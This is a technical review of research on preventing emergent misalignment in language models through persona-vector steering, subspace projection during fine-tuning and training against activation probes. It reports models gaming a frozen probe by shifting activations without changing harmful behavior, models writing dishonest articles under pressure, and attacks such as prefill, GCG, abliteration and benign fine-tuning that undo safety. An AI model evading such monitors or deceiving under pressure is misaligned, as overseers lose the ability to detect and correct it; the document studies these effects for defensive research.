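Chen and Arditi measured the difference between preventative and run-time steering on a more ordinary task, teaching the Qwen model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. A true fact that is absent from a model's earlier training data resembles an invented one, so fine-tuning on many such facts might train the model to hallucinate. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but hallucination also rose. Both kinds of steering could return hallucination to its original level. At the strength this required, accuracy on the new facts was 79% with preventative steering and only 37% with run-time steering. MMLU accuracy stayed about the same with preventative steering but fell substantially with run-time steering.

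The 14-point loss of accuracy on the facts being taught matters, and MMLU wouldn't measure it. Grant and colleagues measured this kind of loss directly by rewriting the evil training answers in capital letters. A selective method would let the model learn the capitals but not the evil. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 99.4% capitals. Preventative steering at a strength of 2 cut the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5 but also cut the capitals to 50.8%. At strengths of 3 and above, it prevented nearly all the evil but also kept the model from learning the capitals.

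The benefit also varies a great deal by trait. In the same study, with the vector added at a single layer, the results included:

| Trait in the training data | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Preventative steering | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil, moderate | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Evil, intense | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.7 | 33.3 | 2 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 56.2 | 1.5 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3 | 86.0 | 2 |
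| Hallucination | Qwen3-4B | 99.2 | 98.5 | 3 |
| Pirate speech | Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The choice of vector matters. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil score in place, and a sycophancy vector rescaled to that length left 95%. A vector can also protect against traits other than its own. Without rescaling, the evil vector at a strength of 5 reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector at the same strength reduced evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. The gradient in the original model predicted this asymmetry: adding the evil vector turned the gradient against both traits, while adding the sycophancy vector turned it against sycophancy alone. A developer could check the gradient before training with little compute, but the check isn't reliable, because it also gave a favorable result for hallucination on the 7-billion-parameter model, where the defense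 was weak.

Preventative steering fails most clearly on hallucination. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested it on the two original models and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Even at the highest strength they tried, 3, hallucination scores stayed at 70% or above on all three. Sycophancy fell further, to 28% on the Llama model but only to 60% and 76% on the Qwen models. These results are hard to reconcile with the fact-learning experiment, where hallucination returned to normal. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer and trained on true facts, while both later teams steered at one layer and trained on answers that display the trait. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

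### Whether movement along the vector tracks the trait

If the vector represents the trait, a model's position along it should indicate how much of the trait the model has. Anthropic used system prompts that encouraged a trait to varying degrees and found that activity along the vector, measured just before the model began its answer, was a good predictor of the trait in that answer.

Activity along the vector also predicted the effects of training data. The researchers scored samples from a large collection of real chats by how much each was expected to increase a trait, then fine-tuned models on the highest-scoring, lowest-scoring or randomly selected samples. The highest-scoring samples induced more of the trait than random ones, and the lowest-scoring ones usually induced less. The pattern held after another model removed samples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining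 samples were not obviously bad, such as requests for romantic roleplay, which activated the sycophancy vector.

The position of a model's activations along a persona vector is a poorer guide to its behavior once the vector has been used in training. In experiments by Grant and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on evil data moved the activations 5.7 units toward evil. Preventative steering moved them 7.0 units the other way, past the original model. By this measure the steered model should have been less evil than the original, but it still scored 33.3 for evil. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the trait in the prompt during training, gave a similar score of 31.6, but with activations 2.2 units toward evil, on the opposite side of the original model. Some of the trait must have been stored along other directions, as happened when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer against their penalty.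 A developer who used the same vector both to prevent a trait and to check for it afterwards could be badly misled.

The test prompt affects the score too. When Grant and colleagues evaluated steered models with a different system prompt from the one used in training, most of the remaining evil disappeared. This means the trait partly depends on context and could return if the model is in the training context again.

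### Adding a direction versus removing it

The persona-vectors paper also discusses projecting out a trait direction during fine-tuning, as CAFT does. This was effective for evil and sycophancy, but the paper's authors suspect that it was a form of preventative steering, because the original model's activations overlap negatively with those two vectors. Projecting out a direction with a positive overlap should give no such protection, since it removes some of the trait. A reader made the same objection to CAFT, but it fitted only one of the two models there.

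Grant and colleagues trained a model on evil data without any steering, but removed the gradient's component along the evil persona vector at every layer. This had almost no effect on the evil trait. After one pass through the data, the model scored 89.6, compared with 90.0 after normal training. When they instead forced that component to point away from evil, the score was 0.5, and when they forced it to point toward evil, even harmless data produced a score of 97.7. The same manipulations along a random direction had no effect. So training can produce the trait without a gradient along the vector, even though such a gradient can control it.

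This suggests that a direction only has to produce the trait to be worth adding, but has to be the one that training would actually use to be worth removing. Drake and Eberstadt followed the persona-vector recipe to build a vector for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without using any misaligned fine-tune. Adding the vector to the original model at run time made 11.5% of its answers misaligned. When they projected the same vector out of a model already misaligned by bad medical advice, 27.3% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 10.1% when they projected out a direction derived from that model's own misaligned answers. Both were run-time edits to finished models, so they don't settle what would happen during training, but they show that a vector that works for adding a trait can work poorly for removing it.

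The arithmetic above implies that adding a bad trait during training should not leave any of it behind. Drake and Eberstadt found no residue when they steered toward their misaligned persona while updating all the weights on insecure code. About 0.5% of answers were misaligned whether they had steered with the persona direction, with a random direction or not at all. Because this kind of training produced almost no misalignment even without steering, the experiment can't show whether steering protects against it.

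### Side effects on refusals

Preventative steering can greatly change how often a model complies with harmful requests while barely changing its MMLU score. Tang and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points for any one trait and model as they increased the steering strength, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly. But with the hallucination vector at a strength of 3, compliance on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 72.3% to 4.4% on the smaller Qwen model, from 91.2% to 6.3% on the larger one and from 61.0% to 22.0% on Llama.

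Most of this recovery in refusals occurred at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96%. Tang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened refusals and that steering largely counteracted this. They did not compare the vector with a random one, so it's unclear how much of the effect depends on the vector's direction. Each result also comes from a single training run.

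The change happened to be welcome, but that isn't guaranteed. The sycophancy vector raised HarmBench compliance on Llama from 8.2% to 11.9%. On the larger Qwen model, HarmBench compliance ended where it started, at 48%, but compliance with the unsafe requests in another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%, an increase that a developer using only HarmBench would have missed.

### Stronger doses, and the reverse use in reinforcement learning

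A fixed vector shifts the activations at every token by the same amount, whether or not the trait is relevant there. Riché and colleagues replace it with a LoRA adapter trained on the unwanted trait. They keep this adapter attached but frozen while a second adapter learns the task, then discard the first. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection. In their comparison, preventative steering had one of the better trade-offs among existing methods between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, ahead of CAFT. A version of the adapter that learns when to apply itself kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more strongly, although the confidence intervals are too wide to say by how much. The adapters also partly suppressed sycophancy in a model without instruction training, where preventative steering failed.

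Reinforcement learning offers a use for the same kind of vector with the opposite aim. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, wanted models to acquire a style, such as expert-level explanations or shorter answers, while still solving math and general-knowledge problems. Their starting point is GRPO, a standard algorithm in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If the model almost never writes in the wanted style, there is little to reward. They therefore generate the answers in each group with different amounts of steering, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, and set the reward to

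r = r₀ + αβ

where r₀ scores correctness, β is the amount of steering and α sets how much the style counts. Zhang and colleagues report better control of four such behaviors than with an ordinary style reward, with accuracy maintained or improved.

Adding a vector instills a behavior in VSPO but prevents one in preventative steering because the two methods add it at different points in training. VSPO uses the vector to generate answers but leaves it out of the model being trained, so the weights have to learn to produce the style themselves. Preventative steering uses answers fixed in advance and adds the vector when computing the loss, so the weights have less to learn. VSPO also rewards the amount of steering rather than the style of the finished answer, so if a vector carries a second trait along with the intended one, as the evil and hallucination vectors seem to, the model may learn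 both.

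## Removing a persona subspace before misalignment forms: a test with controls

The version of CAFT that worked best on insecure code takes its directions from a model that training has already made misaligned. Nadaf tested whether a subspace found before any bad training could prevent the misalignment. Like a persona vector, the subspace comes from contrasting prompts, and Nadaf saved it before starting the fine-tunes that tested it. Nadaf then tried removing it from the activations during training, from the weight gradient during training, and from finished weights. Only removal from the activations prevented misalignment. All experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers.

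### The same words from two supposed speakers

A persona vector compares two sets of answers, so it can pick up differences in wording as well as the trait. Nadaf keeps the wording fixed:

1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation).
2. The model reads that answer back twice. One system prompt describes the speaker as "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and the other describes a cautious and helpful writer.
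3. At each layer, Nadaf takes the mean activation over the answer's tokens in each reading and subtracts the cautious mean from the reckless one.

The answer is identical in both readings, so the difference comes from the prompt's description of the speaker. It shows that the model represents that description, but not that the model would act on it.

Nadaf used 12 questions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. Each question had its own pair of descriptions. Over 24 middle layers, this gives 288 difference vectors per domain, which singular value decomposition reduces to a rank-4 subspace. For the training experiments, Nadaf built a separate subspace of rank at most 4 at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Nadaf calls these subspaces the carrier.

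### What the four domains share

If the columns of U_a and U_b are the directions of two subspaces of rank k, their overlap is

overlap = (1/k) ‖U_aᵀ U_b‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. Two walls that meet at a right angle have one direction in common out of two, so their overlap is 0.5. The four persona subspaces have an average overlap of 0.513, and every pair falls between 0.479 and 0.545. Random subspaces of rank 4 would average 4/5,120, or 0.00078, so the measured overlap is 657 times chance.

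An overlap above chance is easy to get here, because any contrast that the model represents similarly in every domain will produce one. Nadaf also built subspaces for writing style (such as formal versus casual) and for topic in the same way, and their overlaps across domains were 0.801 and 0.455, respectively. So a large overlap is not specific to personas.

A more useful check tests whether the persona subspace is just a style subspace. Nadaf merged the four domains into one rank-8 subspace for each kind of contrast. The merged persona subspace had an overlap of 0.182 with style and 0.097 with topic, both below the preset limit of 0.30. About 82% of the persona subspace therefore lies outside the style subspace. The overlap with style is still far above chance, which makes sense if the model expects a reckless writer to write somewhat differently.

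Drake and Eberstadt found that such overlaps can shrink after whitening, a rescaling that discounts directions along which activations vary a lot anyway. They took a direction from the misaligned answers of each of four fine-tunes, on code, medical, financial and sports data. Whitening reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The largest cosine after whitening was 0.27, between code and medicine. Nadaf's overlaps include no such correction, so part of the 0.513 may come from the general shape of the activation space.

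Nadaf attributes emergent misalignment to bad advice giving the model evidence about who is writing. In this account, the model already represents kinds of authors, and training changes which kind it represents itself as. To test this, Nadaf measured whether the first training update makes misaligned answers more likely. In 69% of 75 groups of questions, an update on insecure code raised that likelihood more than an update on the same code with an educational framing. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect that the two updates shared, and an update on harmless chat had a larger effect than either. The measurement also covers the model's weights in general rather than the persona subspace, so it is weak evidence that training uses that subspace, which removing the subspace tests more directly.

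### Removal during training and injection without it

The main fine-tunes trained LoRA adapters on risky financial advice. In the runs with the intervention, the training code projected the carrier out of the activations at its three layers on every forward pass. Nadaf removed this projection before testing the models. Over three training seeds and 2,100 answers, ordinary fine-tuning produced 27.7% misaligned answers, and fine-tuning with the projection produced none. Projecting out a random subspace of the same rank at the same layers produced 27.5%.

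The result held under several variations. With sports data instead of financial data, the rate was 25.9% without the projection and 0.0% with it. A quarter of the way through training, the ordinary model was already at 30.0% and the projected model was at zero. After a second pass through the data, the ordinary model was at 25.3% and the projected model was at 0.02%. This is encouraging because misalignment gradually returned in longer training under Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty, although two passes are not many.

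The projection might also have worked by disrupting the model's default character. The carrier has an average cosine similarity of 0.565 with the "assistant direction", which other researchers had linked to that character. Nadaf therefore repeated the experiment after removing the assistant direction from the carrier and again found no misaligned answers.

To test whether the carrier can also produce misalignment, Nadaf steered the original model along the carrier's leading direction at run time. The strength α is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.3% at α = 0.15 to 5.6% at 0.2, 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.3, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers in this range. At α = 0.5, fewer than 5% of answers were coherent, so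 stronger steering is uninformative.

The top figure depends on the counting method. Nadaf averages within groups of related questions and excludes answers close to the training topic. Counting every answer equally and including those gives 58.3%. Under either count, the direction can make a model with no bad training give more misaligned answers than the fine-tuned one. Run-time steering with persona vectors had already shown something similar, so the removal during training is the newer result.

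### What the zero leaves open

The projection also eliminated the behavior the data were meant to teach. Nadaf had required the model to keep giving reckless financial advice at a rate within 5 percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning, but the rate fell from 90.2% to 0.0%.

That drop is hard to interpret because the same alignment score determines both results. On financial questions, an answer counts as showing the trained behavior if its alignment score is low enough, so anything that raises alignment everywhere will eliminate the trained behavior by definition. For the same reason, it means little that a model trained on harmless data fully kept its behavior under the projection.

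Being a reckless financial adviser is arguably a specific case of being a reckless adviser, so it may be impossible to keep one without the other. But the projection could also have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, which would matter for writing fiction or explaining scams. Nadaf had prompts for testing this but did not run them on the projected models. CAFT's test was easier in this respect, because writing vulnerable code is a skill that one can measure separately from the model's character. CAFT kept most of that skill.

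The random control matches the carrier's rank and layers, but Nadaf acknowledges that the carrier holds much more of the activation, which is a common weakness of random subspaces as controls. The experiment therefore cannot show whether this particular direction matters or whether removing any subspace the model uses heavily would have worked. Nadaf had built a style subspace in the same way, and projecting it out would have been a natural comparison. The control also used a single random subspace for all three training seeds.

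A reader's objection to CAFT about zero points also applies here. The projection may protect the model as preventative steering does, by pushing the activations toward recklessness. Nadaf did not try replacing the carrier's contents with their usual average, which would remove the information without this push.

### Why blocking the weight gradient did nothing

A developer might expect the same protection from stopping the weights from learning to write into the subspace. Nadaf tested this with adapters on only the two kinds of matrices that write to the residual stream, the output matrices of the attention and MLP modules. At each step, the training code filtered the gradient of B, the factor of the adapter BA that determines what it writes:

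∇B ← (I − U Uᵀ) ∇B

where the columns of U span the carriers of all three layers. Another run did the reverse and kept only the part of the gradient inside the subspace. These runs need their own baseline because they train fewer matrices than the activation experiments:

| Intervention during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Trained behavior |
|---|---|---|
| *Adapters on seven kinds of matrices* | | |
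| None | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Carrier projected out of activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace projected out of activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| *Adapters on two kinds of matrices* | | |
| None | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Carrier removed from weight gradient | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Only the carrier kept in weight gradient | 11.5% | 50.7% |

Removing the carrier from the gradient made no difference. Some algebra shows how misalignment can get around the filter. With an adapter attached, a matrix W turns its input x into Wx + BAx. If the filter works as intended, Uᵀ B = 0, and the part of the output inside the subspace is

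Uᵀ (W x + B A x) = Uᵀ W x

The adapter cannot write into the subspace, but the original matrix W still can, and how much it writes depends on its input x, which adapters in earlier layers can change. Training can therefore strengthen the persona in the subspace without changing W. Projecting the subspace out of the activations prevents this because it removes everything written there, regardless of which weights wrote it.

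Grant and colleagues had a similar result when they removed the gradient along their evil vector and the model still became evil. In Nadaf's experiment, the run that kept only the carrier's part of the gradient still produced 11.5% misaligned answers, so writing directly into the subspace can produce the behavior but isn't necessary for it.

Nadaf also looked for the weight directions that training does use, and extracted a rank-8 subspace of the directions written to by the weight changes in three published misaligned models. In a new fine-tune, 17% of the adapters' squared size lay in this subspace, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. Blocking the subspace reduced the share to below chance, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

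The block also weakened the model's tendency to answer in character rather than refuse, which is a clear drawback. Nadaf compared the log-probabilities of a capable in-character answer and a refusal for requests such as villain dialogue or an explanation of malware. The in-character answer's advantage fell from 9.3 to 3.5 with the block, but was 9.6 when a random subspace was blocked instead.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues had much more success than Nadaf when they blocked weight directions during training on insecure code. They took the directions from an earlier run on the same data and blocked specific pairings of inputs and outputs, whereas Nadaf blocked output directions regardless of the input. So the failure of Nadaf's two filters does not rule out intervening on the weight gradient.

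Results from Drake and Eberstadt also suggest that a behavior can occupy few activation directions but many weight directions. They fully fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice, then kept only the leading singular directions of each weight change. Misalignment rose gradually as they kept more directions, instead of appearing with the first few. Projecting a single direction out of the same model's activations at run time roughly halved misalignment.

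### Editing weights after training

Removing the carrier from a model that is already misaligned works less well than removing it during training. When Nadaf projected the carrier out of a published misaligned model at run time, misaligned answers fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, while projecting out a random subspace produced no reduction. Either the trained model can by then produce the behavior without the carrier, or run-time projection is a weaker intervention.

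A permanent edit would be more useful to a developer who releases the weights. Nadaf tried three and scored each by the log-probability the model gives to a prepared misaligned answer minus the log-probability it gives to a prepared aligned one, averaged over questions. Because the model generates no answers in this test, the score may not match how often it would misbehave.

One edit took the weight changes of three misaligned models and subtracted the part that writes along the carrier. This part made up about 0.3% of each change, close to the 0.23% (12/5,120) expected for a random rank-12 subspace. Subtracting it did not clearly reduce broad misalignment more than it reduced the trained behavior in any of the three models.

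Another edit was meant to remove a disposition to be misaligned from the original model while sparing the ability to portray a bad character. The margin for portraying bad characters fell by more than the margin for misaligned answers (0.46 versus 0.23), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The most informative edit projected the carrier out of six matrices in the original model, the two that write to the residual stream at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Nadaf then tried to bring the behavior back by injecting the carrier's leading direction. The margin passed the threshold at the same dose, α = 0.15, in the edited and unedited models, and rose 21% faster with the dose in the edited one. If the edit had removed the disposition, the edited model should have needed a larger dose. Nadaf also repeated the original extraction on the edited model, and about 97% of the resulting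 carrier lay inside the subspace the edit had cleared.

After the edit, the other layers kept writing into the subspace. Nadaf did not train the model after the edit, so training could not have restored the carrier. The edit changed only six of the model's 96 matrices of these two kinds. The work on refusal showed that editing weights is equivalent to projecting a direction out everywhere only if one edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Nadaf's result therefore shows that a local edit is not enough, but a complete one could do better.

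Even a complete edit might fail the injection test. Editing the matrices that write along a direction does not change the ones that read it, so later layers would respond to an injected vector much as before. This can reasonably be called suppression, because the model no longer produces the signal itself but would still act on it. Removing the disposition in Nadaf's sense would require changing how later layers respond, which none of the three edits is designed to do.

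By this standard the original model has the disposition too, since injection alone made it misaligned. Prevention during training is a more modest goal, because it only has to keep the model as it was. Nadaf did not run the injection test on the models trained with the projection, so we don't know whether they are harder or easier to misalign than the original. Nadaf also did not test them with prompts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found that such prompts could reveal misalignment that standard questions miss. Nadaf gave the model with the six edited matrices a prompt that invites bad behavior. The margin rose, but the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether it crossed the threshold.

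### Other sizes and other kinds of model

All of these results come from one model that had already been through instruction training. The subspace existed before the bad fine-tuning, but Nadaf cannot tell whether it came from pretraining or from the alignment training that followed. Drake and Eberstadt have some evidence on this from the 32-billion-parameter model. A classifier could already read their misalignment direction in the base version, scoring 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They note that pretraining text now includes writing by aligned models, so even a base model isn't free of alignment training's influence.

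Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt ran the same projection during training at two other model sizes, and that misalignment fell in both. In their run on the 32-billion-parameter model, described earlier, the reduction was partial. That run removed a single direction during training on insecure code, whereas Nadaf removed up to four directions at each of three layers and trained on openly bad advice. Either difference could explain why the reduction was partial in their run and complete in Nadaf's.

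The two studies differ on when removal is safe. Drake and Eberstadt recommend it only for data whose harm is hidden, because steering away from the direction backfired on bad medical advice. Nadaf's projection worked completely on financial and sports data, although both are openly harmful. But Nadaf used projection and LoRA, while Drake and Eberstadt used steering and full fine-tuning. The kind of intervention may therefore matter more than the kind of data, but nobody has varied the two separately.

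Drake and Eberstadt also found that the source of a direction affects which models it can steer. When they injected the direction from misaligned answers into the original instruction-trained model, none of 800 answers were misaligned, although a vector built from prompts in that model worked. The same direction did have an effect in the base model and in a model fine-tuned on secure code. Across three seeds, such injections produced 2.8% misaligned answers on average, against about 1.1% for random directions. Nadaf's injection used a direction built from prompts in the model it steered, which may be part of why it worked so well.

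Misalignment may also be concentrated in a few directions in models that process images. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on about 1,500 pairs of face photographs and racially stereotyped answers. They asked it unrelated questions about images and had another model grade the worst of three answers for misalignment from 0 to 100. The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7. On questions without images, the average reached only 41.2, so a text-only test would have understated the misalignment.

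Gulati and Raval found that ten principal components accounted for 60–70% of the variance in the fine-tuned model's activations on misaligned answers. This is weaker evidence for a misalignment subspace than it may seem, because they analyzed the activations themselves rather than how they differed from the original model's. The ten components may mostly describe what the fine-tuned model's activations have in common on any answer.

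Gulati and Raval tried two repairs on the finished model. Subtracting the mean difference between the fine-tuned and original activations at run time lowered the score to 50.4 at best. The same strength at a different layer left the score at 69.1, probably because the subtraction was too strong there and made the answers less coherent. Further fine-tuning on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated domain lowered it to 40.8, still far above the original 1.4. They suggest removing the subspace during fine-tuning as future work, so Nadaf's main result remains untested on a model that takes images.

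## Penalizing activations with probes: harmlessness and honesty

Developers can also leave the activations unedited and add a probe's score to the loss, so that training adjusts the weights to keep the score low. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by a team from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, is an unusually direct test of this idea because the team used probe scores as the only alignment signal, with no example refusals or ratings of the models' answers.

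The danger is that a model learns to lower the probes' scores without changing its behavior. This happened in the harmfulness experiments when the team kept the probes fixed during training, but the models' behavior did change when the team refitted the probes after every step.

The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which came without safety moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which the team had removed the refusal direction, a procedure known as abliteration. Both models readily comply with harmful requests. For honesty, the team trained Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers.

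### The loss, one token at a time

The team first fitted a probe on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset with safety labels. Every token in an answer received that answer's label. A linear probe scores an activation h as

z(h) = wᵀh + b

and a positive score means "harmful". Each training step then went as follows:

1. The model answered 8 harmful and 8 benign prompts.
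2. The training code read the activation at layer 19 for every token of these answers and scored it.
3. The optimizer updated a LoRA adapter to reduce the loss.
4. In the refitted version, the probe trained further on the same 1,500 labeled answers, using the updated model's activations.

The loss has two parts:

L = (1/|T|) Σ_t Σ_k max(0, 1 + z_k(h_t)) + β · KL(p_base ‖ p_θ)

Here T is the set of answer tokens, and k indexes the probes if there are several. The KL divergence measures, on a pool of ordinary harmless exchanges, how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The weight β was 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models.

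Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the probe has w = (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5. The score is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the token's penalty is max(0, 1 + 1) = 2. The penalty falls fastest when h moves opposite to w. Subtracting 0.8w gives (1.2, 1.4), which has a score of 0 and lies on the probe's boundary. The penalty is still 1 because the loss includes a safety margin. Subtracting another 0.8w gives (0.4, 1.8), which has a score of −1 and no penalty. At this score or lower, the token contributes no gradient.

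A single linear probe allows everything on one side of a flat boundary. The team also tried a set of 16 probes, which allows only the region on the safe side of all 16 boundaries. If a token scores 0.3 on one probe and below −1 on the other 15, its penalty is 0.3 − (−1) = 1.3, because scores below −1 add nothing. When fitting the set, the team required benign tokens to satisfy every probe, but each harmful token needed to violate only the probe assigned to it, so different probes can cover different kinds of harm. In the main version, the probes take a learned nonlinear transformation of h as input, which makes the boundaries curved in the original activation space.

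### Why a fixed probe fails

With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the models still helped with harmful requests. Their scores on StrongREJECT, which rates how much an answer helps with a harmful request from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for both models, whether training used one frozen probe or 16.

This happened because the activations for harmful and benign answers all shifted in the same direction, away from the side the probe marks as harmful. The two groups stayed as easy to tell apart as before. Suppose harmful tokens score +1 and benign ones −1. If training lowers every score by 2, they score −1 and −3. The penalty is gone, but the gap between the groups is still 2, and the model can go on writing the same text.

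Refitting the probe undoes this trick, because the new boundary falls halfway between the shifted groups and harmful tokens score +1 again. The labeled answers never change, so shifting all activations equally doesn't lower the penalty. The model's own answers avoid the penalty only if their activations resemble those of the benign examples more than those of the harmful ones. The most direct way to achieve that is to write different answers, which is probably why refitting changed the behavior. The refitted linear probe also turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, so by the end the original direction could be nearly useless. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran their search a second time after misalignment had got around their penalty, and refitting in effect repeats that search at every step.

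A probe can go out of date even if nobody trains against it. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), models learned from rewards that a program could check, and a probe fitted beforehand read whether a problem's answer was derivable. After training, in runs where the models' behavior had collapsed, the probe gave underivable problems average scores of +2 to +13, although a positive score was supposed to mean "derivable". Derivable problems scored higher still, at +22 to +27. The cutoff was wrong but the ranking was mostly intact, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

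### Harmfulness scores

The team saved a checkpoint after each step. Among the checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on three ability tests, they picked the one with the lowest harmfulness on 100 prompts from JailbreakBench. They then scored it on 40 prompts from a different set, ClearHarm, so the following figures don't come from the prompts used for selection. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there.

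| Training | Mistral, plain request | Mistral, prefill | Llama, plain request | Llama, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| One frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| One refitted probe | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 16 frozen probes | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
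| 16 refitted probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Refitting matters far more than the number of probes. The set of 16 scored better than the single probe on Llama, but the order reversed when the team instead discarded the probes after each step and fitted new ones from scratch (0.22 for the set, 0.10 for the single probe). On Mistral, sets of 1 to 64 probes also gave about the same trade-off between harmfulness and ability. Small differences in the table mean little, because in a separate test of the same Llama checkpoints on the same 40 prompts, the team reports 0.35 instead of 0.22 for the single refitted probe and 0.13 instead of 0.05 for the set.

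General ability declined modestly. Three of the four refitted models in the table lost 6 or 7 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but they mostly held steady or improved on math and general knowledge. The models refused at most 6% of harmless requests in XSTest.

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In a comparison on Mistral where every method used the same pairs, training with refitted probes gave a better trade-off than DPO at 500 to 1,000 pairs, but DPO caught up at 5,000. Probe training also beat run-time steering at every data size. The same scores were used both to select each method's best checkpoints and to plot them, so the results for every method are somewhat inflated.

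The DPO results on Llama are suspiciously poor, since 5,000 pairs worked no better than 750. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its developer's safety training intact, is a more demanding comparison. It scored 0.09 on plain requests, about the same as the better probe-trained models. Under the prefill attack it scored 0.59, while the abliterated version scored 0.07 after training with 16 refitted probes. Conventional safety training often acts mainly on the first few words of an answer, whereas the probe penalty applies to every token.

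The team also used GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to the request. The probe-trained models scored low here too (0.01–0.13), but the attack also lowered the harmfulness scores of the models without probe training, from 0.73 to 0.52 for Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.34 for the abliterated Llama. This makes GCG a poor test of the defense. The team also notes that none of the attacks was designed to get around the probes.

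### What the models do instead of refusing

At the selected checkpoints with refitted probes, the probe-trained models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful prompts. More often, they reinterpreted the request as a harmless one. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama explained that in cooking a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish, and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers only appeared to comply, for example with a program built from functions that don't exist.

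A large share of answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text, such as a sentence repeated over and over or a list of numbers with nothing after them. Mistral's score of 0.01 is therefore partly due to incoherent output on harmful topics, since StrongREJECT doesn't distinguish incoherent answers from sensible refusals. Some coherent answers had an inappropriate tone. One reply to a request for help driving someone to suicide began by calling it a wonderful topic, then gave advice on supporting a person in crisis.

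Much of this follows from the loss, which penalizes certain activations but doesn't specify what a good answer would be. The KL term keeps the model close to its original behavior only on harmless exchanges, so nothing in the loss rewards coherence when the prompt is harmful. Adding a few well-written refusals to the training data might fix this, but the experiment would then no longer isolate the effect of the probes.

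The models trained with refitted probes rarely refuse, so removing their refusal directions (abliteration) has little effect. It changed their harmfulness scores by between −0.03 and +0.07, but raised the original Llama 3 8B Instruct's score from 0.09 to 0.76.

However, ordinary fine-tuning reversed the safety gains. After the team fine-tuned four probe-trained Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, all four became harmful again. The model trained against 16 refitted probes went from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama 3 8B Instruct barely changed after the same fine-tuning, from 0.11 to 0.12. The team suggests, but did not test, that probe training makes only a small update to an abliterated model and that further training easily overrides this update. A developer who fine-tunes such a model for a customer could therefore undo its safety without using any harmful examples.

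### Honesty under pressure

MASK tests honesty by asking a model plainly what it believes, then pressuring it to say otherwise. An answer is dishonest if it contradicts the stated belief. For example, Qwen3-14B said that *Tyrannosaurus rex* existed, but when a user demanded a forceful article arguing that it never did, the model wrote one with invented whistleblowers. After probe training, it replied that the claim was false and described the fossil evidence.

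The team fitted these probes on honest and dishonest answers from a dataset in which models follow instructions to deceive. They applied the penalty at 16 layers and trained for 30 steps. With refitted probes, the share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.70 with the set of 16 nonlinear probes. The share reached 0.75 with a set of linear probes. Ability scores stayed close to the original model's, and answers remained coherent, unlike in the harmfulness experiments.

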